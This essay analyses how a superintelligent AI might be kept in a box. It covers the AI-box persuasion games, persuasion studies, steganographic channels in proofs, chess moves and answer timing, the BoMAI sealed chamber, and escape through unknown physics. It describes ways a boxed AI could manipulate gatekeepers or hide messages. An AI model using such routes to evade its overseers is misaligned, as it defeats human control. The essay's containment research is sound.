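Even careful designers let some data in, and a superintelligence might infer more from it than they expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made this argument in the 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In the story, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. After seven weeks astronomers have 4.2 million bits, which seem to encode a picture, and more pictures follow at ten-year intervals. From these, humanity works out the physics of another universe and then the psychology of its inhabitants, who are running our universe as a simulation. The aliens are not very intelligent, and people persuade them to provide internet access, then use it to start building machines in the aliens' world without being suspected. This takes humanity half a billion years, which is three days for the aliens.

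In Yudkowsky's story, the humans represent the boxed AI. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepted that information theory sets a limit, since one bit can be expected to rule out no more than half of the remaining possibilities. That limit is too loose to protect a box's designers, because twenty bits could pick out one possibility from about a million, and 4.2 million bits could pick out one when the number of possibilities has more than a million digits.

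A computational physicist who blogs as titotal has argued that most of the bits in a webcam picture don't help anyone find the laws of physics. A superintelligence could plausibly work out from two or three frames of a falling apple that objects exist, that space has three dimensions and that the apple accelerates. Further frames of the same scene would add less and less.

Under Newton's law, masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move together. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is less than three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about seven billion times as hard. In ten seconds, each apple would move just over a billionth of a metre towards the other. titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, but a webcam couldn't detect either. To explain the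 fall by attraction between masses, the AI would have to assume an enormous unseen object below the picture. It would be simpler to suppose the camera was on an accelerating spaceship.

General relativity is even harder to infer from a video of an apple, which doesn't show the tiny discrepancies in Mercury's orbit and in the path of starlight past the Sun that astronomers used to confirm the theory. titotal also revealed that the apple and grass illustrating the post were computer graphics, made by software that contained no law of gravity. A boxed AI would have to consider that its own pictures might also be simulated.

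Some of this disagreement comes from the word "hypothesis". The equations of general relativity are short, so a mind that listed simple theories might well include them without any reason to prefer them. titotal granted this, but argued that what matters is whether the AI learns enough to achieve anything.

In that practical sense titotal has the better argument. An escape also depends on particular facts, such as who reads the output and what they want. No system, however intelligent, can infer the name of an employee's first cat from data that has no connection with it, and Yudkowsky himself describes the same limit.

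### Systems that have read the internet

Language models learn from huge collections of web pages, which davidad gave as examples of careless data. A system trained on them doesn't need to deduce gravity from an apple, because the data includes physics textbooks. The data also covers psychology, computer security and probably AI containment.

In December 2022 a follow-up to davidad's post nevertheless called boxing "surprisingly easy". It argued that a deterministic sandbox stops everything except random hardware errors, and that nobody can learn from pure randomness, so an AI cannot learn virology unless someone supplies the data. It also claimed that the method would reduce performance little or not at all, so even selfish companies would adopt it.

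The replies mostly disputed the promise about performance. An AI that knows nothing of people, technology or the economy can't do many of the tasks that companies want done. To design a faster processor, for example, it would need to know how existing factories work and what customers would accept. It would need to know a lot of chemistry and biology to cure cancer, and to understand people to win an election. Competitors would keep adding data to get better results. Other replies doubted that anyone could filter out all the implicit information, since even a set of abstract science problems reveals something about the people who chose them. The follow-up's author conceded that usefulness might be a serious concern but still wanted to test how much a boxed system could do.

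The sandbox half of the proposal is more convincing than the data half. A model trained on the internet has learned what people are like in general, but if its owners seal it in a deterministic machine, it can't find out who is on duty unless it receives that information. The owners would have to remove the kind of traces that let an agent in AISI's experiment identify its operator. They would also have to be careful what they ask, because each question reveals what they know and want.

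### The AI-box games

If a system already understands people, the safety of the box depends more on what the system can say to them. People had often told Yudkowsky that a gatekeeper could simply refuse to release an AI. In 2002 he began testing this claim in a game, playing the AI in a private text chat while someone else played the gatekeeper.

The rules Yudkowsky published after the second game require the gatekeeper to talk for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides to release the AI. Tricks don't count, and neither does persuading the gatekeeper to accept a dangerous blueprint. The AI player may promise anything within the story but can't offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including flat refusal, but must stay engaged. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

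Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeepers to release him in the first two games, staking $10 on the first and $20 on the second. According to *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he then played three more after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first of these and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked how losing affected him. He never published the transcripts and disclosed only that he had used no special trick and "just did it the hard way".

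These games show that a two-hour conversation can change the mind of someone who has firmly decided to refuse. If an unaided human can persuade them, a superintelligence presumably could too. The games don't measure how often this would happen. Three releases in five games are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and that range assumes a random sample, which these games were not. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

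The results are harder to interpret because the first two gatekeepers risked very little by giving in. The third, who still supported boxing after the game, said the money had not mattered to them and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to hold out. Yudkowsky's two losses fit this explanation, but a real AI could offer real rewards, which the rules forbid. Without the transcripts, nobody can judge whether the winning arguments would work outside a game.

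Other players have had mixed results. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that Tuxedage won once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI. Tuxedage then lost two paid games as the AI, one of which lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. People choose whether to play and whether to publish, so combining these reports would not give a reliable win rate either.

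In all of Yudkowsky's games, a single person could release the AI, and he suggested trying a committee. If each of three gatekeepers had a 60% chance of giving in, and they decided independently, requiring all three to agree would lead to release about 22% of the time. If any one of them could open the box alone, the figure would be about 94%. The rule for release can therefore make a large difference, although real gatekeepers wouldn't decide independently if they all read the same messages.

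### Persuasion measured in 2026

Experiments now provide better evidence about persuasion, though their participants were easier targets than a gatekeeper. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Among people who started out opposed, 48% supported the policy after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

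In a test with real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The most useful result for a box's designers came from limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies. It normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second. When the researchers held it to about 55 words and a 92-second delay, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it, and the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the different groups of persuaders, that number predicted persuasive effect very well. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

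Limiting the AI's message length and speed therefore removed its superhuman advantage, but it still persuaded people. The slowed AI matched the trained debaters, who moved opinions by 9.7 points. At 55 words a message, the AI wrote about 350 words in a whole conversation, or roughly one page. A superintelligence might need fewer words than these models did.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This suggests waiting several months before confirming any decision to release the system, and keeping the people who confirm it away from the system in the meantime. This precaution wouldn't help if a gatekeeper could open the box alone while still persuaded.

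Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a slower and less obvious approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot to get used to for four weeks. Over the next eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Support moved by about 1 percentage point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

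The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities, 40% of the people in that group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned it. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to favour it. These discussions changed attitudes about five times as much as the eight weeks with the covert chatbot, and part of the effect remained three weeks later.

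A gatekeeper is more like the people in that second test, because the gatekeeper has to read what the system writes, and much of it may be about the system itself. The owners could give the system fewer chances to bring up its confinement by asking only about subjects such as mathematics, where such a remark would look out of place.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that the strong effects seen in studies have not appeared in the world at large. The maintainer who refused malicious code from an AI agent during AISI's tests in July is at least one example of resistance. But a political campaign has to reach millions of busy people, while a boxed AI may need to reach only one, who is paid to be attentive. None of these studies asked anyone to break a rule they had promised to keep. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also distinguished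 persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which deceives them and which a hostile system could also use.

### Narrower answers

The surest way to limit persuasion is to stop the system from writing freely. If it must choose from N answers that people fixed in advance, each answer carries at most log₂ N bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice from 1,000 answers carries at most about ten.

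Even a very narrow format can let information through. In the forum discussion *Isolated AI with no chat whatsoever*, one participant imagined a superintelligence that could only play chess. It might gradually learn about the outside world from its opponents' moves, and it could send a message through its own. The average chess position has about 35 legal moves, so the choice of one move can carry roughly five bits. A system playing to win would have less freedom, but if it had two equally good moves on each of 40 turns, it could still send 40 bits a game.

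The timing of an answer also carries information, and davidad noted that this information travels as far as the output does. If an answer can arrive at any second in a month, its timing can carry about 21 bits, far more than a "yes" does. Releasing answers only at noon each day reduces this to about five bits, and releasing them at one fixed time removes the timing information entirely.

The capacity of an output channel doesn't determine how much harm its output can cause. The answer to "Is this system safe to release?" takes only one bit, but a false "yes" could lead the system's keepers to make a fatal mistake. A short answer is safe only if people can check it or if the consequences of either answer would be acceptable.

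### A proof that nobody has to read

Mathematics offers such a check. People or AIs can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and a computer then verifies every step. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users in 2021 to validate a complicated new proof. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that by September 2026 OpenAI had written its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, entirely in Lean. A separate team working on related equations held back one of its results because Lean had not finished checking it.

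On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he found with Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. A 76,000-line version followed on November 25, and computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions.

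People could accept the result without trusting Claude, as long as they trusted the checking program and knew that the proof assumed nothing extra and established the right statement. Humans had already written that statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's public library. A boxed superintelligence could therefore prove a theorem to people who had good reason to think it was lying.

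But a correct proof can still carry a message, because any theorem has infinitely many valid proofs and the author can choose among them, since the checker accepts them all. The table compares the raw size of several outputs, assuming six characters a word, 40 characters a line and eight bits a character.

| Output | Size in bits | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | The system |
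| One item from a list of 1,000 | 10 | The system |
| The AI's side of a slowed conversation | 17,000 | Their own judgement |
| The AI's side of a normal conversation | 92,000 | Their own judgement |
| The 76,000-line proof | 24 million | The checker and the statement |
| The 17-million-line proof | 5.4 billion | The checker and the statement |
| The checker's verdict alone | 1 | The checker and the statement |

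The longer proof is about 1% of the size of the 70-billion-parameter model in MIRI's example. Most of its text can't change without breaking the proof, so it could hide much less than its full size. But if each line allowed one choice between two equally valid wordings, the 17 million lines could hide about 1,060 pages. The shorter version could hide about five pages, which is still more than the slowed AI needed to change people's minds. These figures estimate only how much could be hidden, and there is no evidence that Claude hid anything in either version.

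The owners of a box could write a statement for the system to prove and keep the proof inside. The system would submit its proof to a checker on a separate machine, and a single light would show whether it had passed. The system could withhold a proof, but it couldn't make a correct checker accept an invalid one. Because the checker would be reading a file from a hostile system, it would need to be small, and it would help to run several independent versions on machines the owners could wipe without losing anything important.

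One bit would have been enough to report that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but mathematicians usually also want to know why, so someone would have to read the proof. Software could first delete the comments, rename everything by a fixed rule and cut unnecessary steps. That would leave less room for a hidden message but wouldn't guarantee that none remained. The system would also have to work alone, because guiding its approach, as Alpöge guided Claude's, requires a two-way conversation.

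Few other questions allow this kind of check. Yampolskiy's question about which cancer treatment to test first also has a one-bit answer, but no program can verify that answer. If the system deliberately named the worse treatment, the scientists might not find out until the trial was over.

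## Whether unknown physics could defeat a sealed box

Every defence described so far relies on known physics. Engineers use metal walls to stop radio because they know how radio waves behave in metal, and soft mounts to stop vibration because they know how sound travels through solids. A superintelligence might understand nature better than its keepers. Some critics of containment argue that it could then send signals through the walls by a means nobody had thought to block.

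This argument is easier to judge against a specific box. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives the most explicit sealed design.

### Glass, vacuum and concrete

The chamber is part of a proposal for a safe AI called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI writes text on a screen, a human operator types back a reply and a score, and BoMAI chooses whatever it expects to earn the highest total score in the current session. The operator and the computer share a locked room, and opening the door ends the session. If nothing gets out while the door is closed, BoMAI could affect the outside world only after the session ended, which would be too late to raise its score, so it would have no reason to try.

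The operator sits in a glass box. A near-vacuum surrounds the glass, followed by a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and a second concrete box inside a Faraday cage. The computer sits in the inner wall of the inner concrete box, so the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass, and opens the door by blocking one particular beam.

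| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Glass box | Keeps the operator away from the hardware and holds in air and objects |
| Two near-vacuums | Stop sound, and reveal any breach because escaping air raises the pressure |
| Inner concrete box | Holds the computer, lasers and pressure sensors |
| Faraday cage | Blocks radio and other electromagnetic waves at the relevant frequencies |
| Lead on the outer concrete (optional) | Blocks muons, particles that rain down from the upper atmosphere |

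If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the equipment erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole chamber with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues thought the operator's job would still be much safer than a coal miner's or an astronaut's, and that a nation or a large company could afford the setup.

The hardest part is the solid support under the glass box, because vibration and heat can travel through it. Cohen and colleagues argue that the designers have to deal with only a finite band of frequencies. A person can't release enough energy in one session to produce very high frequencies, and very low frequencies can't carry much information before the session ends. One section of the support would weaken vibrations in that band, perhaps by detecting and cancelling them, and the next would mask what remains with random noise.

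Under the Shannon–Hartley formula, the support could carry about five bits an hour if the band were a million hertz wide and the signal a billion times weaker than the noise. Cohen and colleagues left the detailed design of the support to engineers.

Their argument rests on three physical assumptions:

1. Information can cross space only by matter waves (sound and vibration), packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
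2. The operator can't start a nuclear reaction using only a human body and clothes.
3. The operator can't control the emission of any massive particles that pass through glass.

Two of these assumptions concern the operator, and the conclusion limits what the operator can signal during a session. The computer is outside the glass, has fewer layers around it and draws electricity. In an online discussion, Cohen added that the second vacuum and the cage would block the computer's sound and light, and that the owners could cap its power supply. The computer's containment is less developed than the operator's, although it matters more if a superintelligence tries to signal through its own hardware.

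Cohen and colleagues also considered some exotic channels within known physics. Neutrinos pass through almost everything, but a human body blocks them very slightly better than air does, so someone with a good enough detector could work out where the operator was standing. But a typical person blocks only about one neutrino every few years.

Gravitational waves are even less promising. By the standard formula, a person spinning with outstretched arms at about one and a half turns a second would radiate roughly 10⁻⁴⁶ watts. If gravity comes in quanta, as most physicists expect, that is about one quantum every few hundred thousand years. Physics allows both channels, but neither could carry a useful message out of the chamber.

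### The objection from a better theory

Cohen presented the idea in an online post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, and offered prizes for good objections. One reader did not trust a locked door with a kill switch to contain a superintelligence, so Cohen described the chamber in reply. The response was that the new design seemed thorough as engineering, but there were still too many unknowns.

The objection is that people can prove something impossible only according to a particular theory of physics. This rarely matters to engineers, because their rivals use the same theory, but a superintelligence might have a better one. The example in the discussion was the Alcubierre drive, a hypothetical device that would carry a ship faster than light by contracting the space in front of it and expanding the space behind. The equations of general relativity permit it, but it would need more negative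 energy than anyone knows how to produce.

Cohen first replied that nobody outside could receive a signal of an unknown kind, and that if physicists discovered a new channel, the owners could shut the system down or change the chamber. But an unknown effect might not need a receiver, since it might push on matter directly or pass into a known channel. Cohen conceded that the first reply had been hasty.

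The second reply replaces the claim of impossibility with a claim about probability. Suppose an isolated person or computer has a total of x joules of energy and can use at most y joules a second. Cohen thought it extremely unlikely, for reasonable values of x and y, that the true laws of physics would let it transmit information by any route other than the known ones. A proof that the known routes are closed would therefore still be useful, even though it depends on a physical assumption.

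This framing is sensible, but Cohen did not estimate the probability. A resting person gives off about 100 watts, whereas a modern rack of AI servers can draw more than 100,000, so an assumption that is safe to make about the operator is a stronger claim when made about the computer.

The discussion also raised the point that a box doesn't have to be perfect if the AI inside has no reason to leave, and that the AI doesn't have to be safe if it can't leave. BoMAI is supposed to have no reason to leave, because influencing the operator would be an easier way to earn a high score than breaking through concrete. The owners of a superintelligence with unknown aims couldn't count on this, so their chamber would have to withstand a determined escape attempt.

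### What the pessimists concede

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that building a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, argue against boxes without relying on unknown physics. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that preventing an AI from affecting the world is not that hard. People could bury its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never go near them. They describe such an AI as "safe, but useless."

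Yudkowsky and Soares's objection applies once people want something from the system. Suppose it can talk only to a woman named Alice, who hopes to obtain new technology. She will have to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand, and the AI can then act in the physical world through her. It wouldn't need to manipulate her, although Yudkowsky and Soares think it probably could.

New physics matters more in their account of what happens after an AI gets access to the world. The book's chapter *We'd Lose* addresses the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. The book compares humanity to the Aztecs who saw Spanish ships arrive and could not have guessed that the strangers carried sticks that killed from a distance. Yudkowsky has also imagined sending the plans for an air conditioner back a thousand years. A skilled craftsman might build it but would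 still be astonished when cold air came out, because nobody then knew how pressure and temperature are related.

The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) gives another version, in which a chimpanzee climbs a tree and feels safe from humans. It could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. On this view, people who call it physically impossible for an AI to cross an air gap may not be clever enough to see how it could.

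These comparisons are a good reason for humility, but they don't fit a sealed computer very well. The Spanish brought guns made in foundries, the humans under the tree had workshops, and the air conditioner works only if the craftsman builds it. A boxed AI needs people to build its tools, so the comparisons are a stronger reason to avoid building its inventions than to doubt the concrete around it. Physicists have also spent more than a century measuring what passes through walls, whereas the chimpanzee never tested what could reach it in the tree.

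### Known effects that nobody expected

Known physics can also surprise designers. The Spectre and Rowhammer attacks surprised the computer industry, but both used ordinary electronics. Two experiments at the University of Sussex show that a search can easily find physical effects that no designer had in mind.

In 1996 Adrian Thompson used a program to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1,000 hertz signal from a 10,000 hertz one. The program loaded random designs onto a reconfigurable chip, measured how well each one worked, and combined and altered the best of them, repeating this for thousands of generations. The circuit could use 100 of the chip's cells but had no clock, which digital circuits normally use to keep their parts in step.

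The final circuit did the job almost perfectly with fewer than half of the cells. Some of those cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. They apparently influenced their neighbours in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The design also performed worse on a different part of the chip, so it depended on physical details of the place where it had evolved.

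In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a stranger result from using a similar method to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. One successful candidate amplified radio waves from a nearby computer instead of producing its own signal, and used the tracks on the circuit board as its antenna. The search had produced a radio receiver, although nobody had asked for one or supplied a part meant to act as an antenna.

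Blind trial and error found these effects, so a superintelligence could presumably find more. But both searches tested every candidate on real hardware and measured the result. davidad's deterministic sandbox removes that feedback, because a program that always returns the same answer provides no information about the chip it runs on. This suggests that a box should contain no reconfigurable chips and no sensors that the AI doesn't need. A metal enclosure also weakens the electromagnetic effects that these circuits probably used, whether or not the designers predicted them.

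An overlooked effect can be far larger than anyone expects. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 its designers expected. The physicist Michael Nielsen explains in *Which Future?* (2026) that the bomb contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had believed that one of them, lithium-7, would be inert. It turned into tritium, a fuel for the explosion, far faster than they expected. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation.

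Nielsen calls this a deadly possibility "latent in nature" that outstanding scientists had failed to anticipate. But in 1946, physicists had correctly concluded that a thermonuclear explosion would not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Expert calculations about untested conditions can be right or badly wrong. The lithium-7 mistake was about how fast a reaction would go, and better measurements could have corrected it without a new theory.

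The owners of a box can guard against overlooked effects by running the equipment with test programs, measuring everything that comes out, adding a wide safety margin and paying people to look for leaks, though none of these steps guarantees success. Unknown physics is harder to guard against because the owners wouldn't know what to measure.

### How much room is left for new forces

Physicists know that their theories are incomplete, since they can't say what dark matter is or fully combine gravity with quantum theory. But these gaps don't imply that an undiscovered force could carry a message out of a computer.

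In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll argued that the laws underlying everyday life are already known. Carroll starts from the Core Theory, which combines the known particles and forces with general relativity where gravity is weak. It is an effective field theory, meaning it gives reliable answers up to a certain energy even if unknown physics appears above it. Undiscovered heavy particles would affect low-energy experiments mainly by slightly changing quantities that physicists measure anyway, such as the mass of the electron.

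To affect an ordinary object, an undiscovered particle has to interact with the object's electrons, protons and neutrons. Quantum field theory implies that if a new particle can bounce off an electron, then an electron and its antiparticle can collide and produce the new particle, at a rate that theorists can calculate. Colliders have carried out such collisions for decades, so any particle they missed must be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly interacting to matter in everyday life.

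Physicists test for new long-range forces by hanging small weights from a very fine fibre and looking for an unexplained twist. These tests have ruled out new forces as strong as gravity at distances down to less than a tenth of a millimetre.

Carroll was writing about tables, chairs and human beings. Applying the argument to an AI box is an inference, but it seems fair because a computer is also an everyday object made of ordinary matter. The voltage across a transistor is about one volt, so an electron crossing it gains about one electronvolt. Carroll takes the Core Theory to be reliable up to around 100 billion electronvolts. A server rack uses a lot of power but spreads it over an enormous number of electrons, whereas making a heavy new particle requires concentrating energy in a single collision.

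An unknown long-range force between ordinary objects a metre apart would be weaker than gravity. At that distance, a 100 kg computer attracts a 1 kg object with a gravitational force of about seven billionths of a newton, roughly the weight of a speck of dust. To send a signal, the computer would also have to vary the unknown force, and running a program hardly moves any of its mass.

### Light through a wall, and a message through rock

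Some physicists have run experiments that try to send light through a solid wall. They shine a laser at the wall inside a strong magnetic field. A few of the photons (particles of light) might turn into hypothetical particles called axions, pass through the wall and turn back into photons on the other side. An AI would need to do something quite similar to send a signal through shielding.

The most sensitive experiment of this kind is ALPS II, at the DESY laboratory in Hamburg. Its 24 superconducting magnets stretch more than 100 metres on each side of the wall, and mirrors build up the light. Its first search, in 2024, found no such particles and set limits more than twenty times stricter than earlier experiments had.

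For the lightest axions, the upper limit on how strongly they interact with light was about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ inverse gigaelectronvolts. At that strength, a photon passing once through magnets like these would have at most about a 3 in 10²⁶ chance of getting through the wall. A kilowatt of infrared light would send through at most about one photon every hour or two.

A photon would be far less likely to get through the wall of a box than through the wall in ALPS II, because the chance scales with the fourth power of the product of the magnetic field's strength and length. A field like that of a fridge magnet, extending a metre on each side of the wall, would reduce the chance by a further factor of about 10¹⁹. A kilowatt source would then need much longer than the age of the universe to send a single photon through. ALPS II tests only for particular hypothetical particles, so it can't rule out every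 unknown channel, but it shows how weak one well-studied candidate must be.

Neutrinos, unlike axions, are known to exist, and in 2012 physicists at Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, used them to send a message. They encoded the word "neutrino" in pulses from a particle beam, which travelled about a kilometre, including 240 metres of earth, to an underground detector weighing about 170 tons. The link carried 0.1 bits per second, with about 1% of the bits wrong. A page of text would take about 44 hours to send at that rate, and a terabyte of model weights about 2.5 million years.

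Neutrinos are the clearest example of a channel that no box can block. But the transmitter used to demonstrate this was one of the most powerful particle accelerators in the world. An ordinary computer cannot produce a controlled neutrino beam, and hardly anyone outside would have a suitable detector. The owners could easily prevent this sort of signal by keeping particle accelerators away from the AI.

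### Doubts about Carroll's argument

One difficulty is that the argument depends on the theory it defends. In *Renormalization Group Realism* (2018), the philosopher Laura Ruetsche examined the claim that low-energy physics will survive whatever physicists discover at higher energies. The mathematics behind this claim compares only quantum field theories with one another. If the true theory is not a quantum field theory, the mathematics doesn't show that the low-energy predictions would stay the same. Ruetsche wrote before Carroll's paper appeared, but her point applies to it and resembles the objection that Cohen faced.

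The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had raised a broader doubt in *The Dappled World* (1999). She argued that physicists test their laws mostly in carefully arranged conditions, and that nobody is entitled to assume the same laws govern everything elsewhere. Philip Goff, who has debated Carroll about consciousness, thinks people understand too little about the brain to be sure that known physics fully explains it. These doubts apply less to a computer chip than to a brain, because a chip is itself a carefully arranged device and engineers constantly check that it behaves as their equations predict.

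The discovery of radio waves is a better example for the objectors. An engineer in 1860 could reasonably have sealed an electric telegraph in a brick room, cut its wires and declared it isolated. But electric sparks give off radio waves, which pass through brick. James Clerk Maxwell had not yet predicted these waves, and Heinrich Hertz did not demonstrate them until the late 1880s. Ordinary electrical equipment, running at ordinary energies, could therefore have sent signals out of the room through a channel that was still unknown.

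Carroll replies to such examples that physicists now know much more about where their theory applies. In 1860 nobody had discovered the electron. In 2023 physicists at Northwestern University measured the strength of the electron's magnetism to about one part in eight trillion, and the result agreed with theory to about one part in a trillion. Any undiscovered force acting on electrons must either be too weak to cause a larger disagreement or cancel out in this measurement and many others. A better theory might explain the results differently, but it would still have to reproduce them, just as general relativity reproduces Newton's predictions for a falling apple.

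Together, these arguments imply that Cohen's probability is very small, although nobody can calculate it. The evidence is strongest against a new force that acts on ordinary matter in a simple way. It is weaker against an effect that appears only in unusual arrangements no one has tried, and a superintelligence might look for such arrangements.

If an unknown physical effect could defeat the box, adding more layers might not help, because a force that passed through one concrete wall would probably pass through the next. It would also defeat every box of the same design, so the risk doesn't accumulate like the risk of a worn seal or a careless guard. If no usable effect exists, the chance of escape by this route is zero however long the system is contained.

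### Discovering physics from inside

Even if a usable effect exists, the system has to find it, and titotal has argued that an AI would probably need new experiments to work out a theory of everything. But an AI that has read the internet already knows the established laws of physics, and titotal thinks it wouldn't need a complete theory to be dangerous.

Known laws can also be too hard to calculate with, a limit titotal knows from working in computational physics. In quantum mechanics, the state of an atom depends on the positions of all its electrons at once. An iron atom has 26 electrons with three coordinates each, or 78 coordinates. A table with only ten values for each coordinate would need 10⁷⁸ entries, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

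Physicists avoid such tables by using approximations. A popular one, density functional theory, tracks only how densely the electrons fill each region of space. It is very useful, but measurements of silicon show that its standard versions underestimate by about half the energy needed to free an electron to carry current.

A superintelligence could invent better approximations, but without measurements it would have more trouble learning where they failed. This would seriously handicap a system planning to use a subtle effect in its own hardware. It might have only one attempt before its operators noticed, and it might never find out whether that attempt had worked.

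A sealed AI may also lack the data it needs to discover new physical laws. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* argues that better algorithms can't replace missing data, because "a computer can't learn from what isn't there". The article was responding to a forecast of very rapid progress in which robots would collect whatever data the AI lacked, but a boxed AI would have no robots to do this.

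But old data can sometimes support a new theory. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's laws predict, by about 43 arcseconds a century according to later measurements. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the difference with general relativity. A superintelligence trained on published research could search an enormous number of measurements for similar clues, and might well find a better theory that way. However, a discrepancy that small doesn't usually lead to a device that anyone could build from an ordinary computer, and the superintelligence would still be unable to test one.

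By late 2026, AI systems had contributed to theoretical physics. Jack Clark reported in *Import AI 480* that a start-up called Physical Superintelligence had proved a conjecture in quantum physics. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that on October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The computer-checked proof established that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in three dimensions of space and one of time.

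A committee of five outside experts, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), they also criticised it for not properly crediting the earlier human work it relied on. The result solves half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle must have a mass greater than zero, was still open in late November.

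Physicists have used Yang–Mills theory successfully for about half a century, although no one has yet proved that it is well defined in four dimensions. A proof would put the theory on firmer mathematical ground but would not add a force or a particle. A sealed system could do this kind of work, because a computer can check a proof without outside data. Checking whether a proposed new force exists requires observations of nature, so the system might write down a hundred consistent theories and be unable to tell which of them describes nature.

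To escape through unknown physics, the AI would therefore need an effect that exists, that a computer's ordinary currents can control, that it can discover with little or no feedback, and that does something useful on the other side of the wall. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that a controllable effect exists, a 10% chance that the AI would then discover it, and a 10% chance that it would be useful outside. The overall chance would be one in 10,000. These figures could easily be wrong by a large factor, but each additional requirement lowers the result.

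People could remove most of these obstacles for the AI by asking it for new physics and building the experiments it suggested. This would give it the measurements it lacked and perhaps the equipment. Nielsen argues that a deep enough understanding of nature can always serve both good and harmful purposes, and worries that a superintelligence would uncover unknown dangers ten or a hundred times faster than people have. The owners of a box would therefore have to treat a proposed experiment as much riskier than a proof. They might not understand the experiment's purpose even if they recognized every part.

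### An attacker who invents new physics

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, a 2025 paper from the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose treating a superintelligence as an extremely capable but limited opponent. They suggest building safeguards on limits that come from mathematics, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. They present this as a hypothesis that needs testing and don't promise a perfect defence.

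In one example, two people, Alice and Bob, want to exchange a message without an AI called AIvan reading it. At first AIvan can find stored encryption keys, and by the end of the scenario it can invent new physics. The defenders respond by moving the keys offline, shielding the equipment with metal, adopting encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and finally using a one-time pad.

A one-time pad is a random key that is as long as the message and that nobody ever uses again. Suppose the message is 1011 and the key is 0110. The sender changes each bit of the message where the key has a 1 and leaves it alone where the key has a 0, which gives 1101. Someone who intercepts 1101 can't tell whether the message was 1011 with the key 0110, or 0000 with the key 1101, or any of the other 14 possibilities. If M is the message and C is the encrypted version, then:

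P(M | C) = P(M)

Seeing the encrypted message doesn't change the probability of any possible message of that length. Faster computers wouldn't help AIvan, and neither would a breakthrough like the attack on HAWK, because the pad's security doesn't depend on a problem being hard to solve. New physics would help only if it let AIvan predict the random key, or read the key or the message where Alice or Bob kept it.

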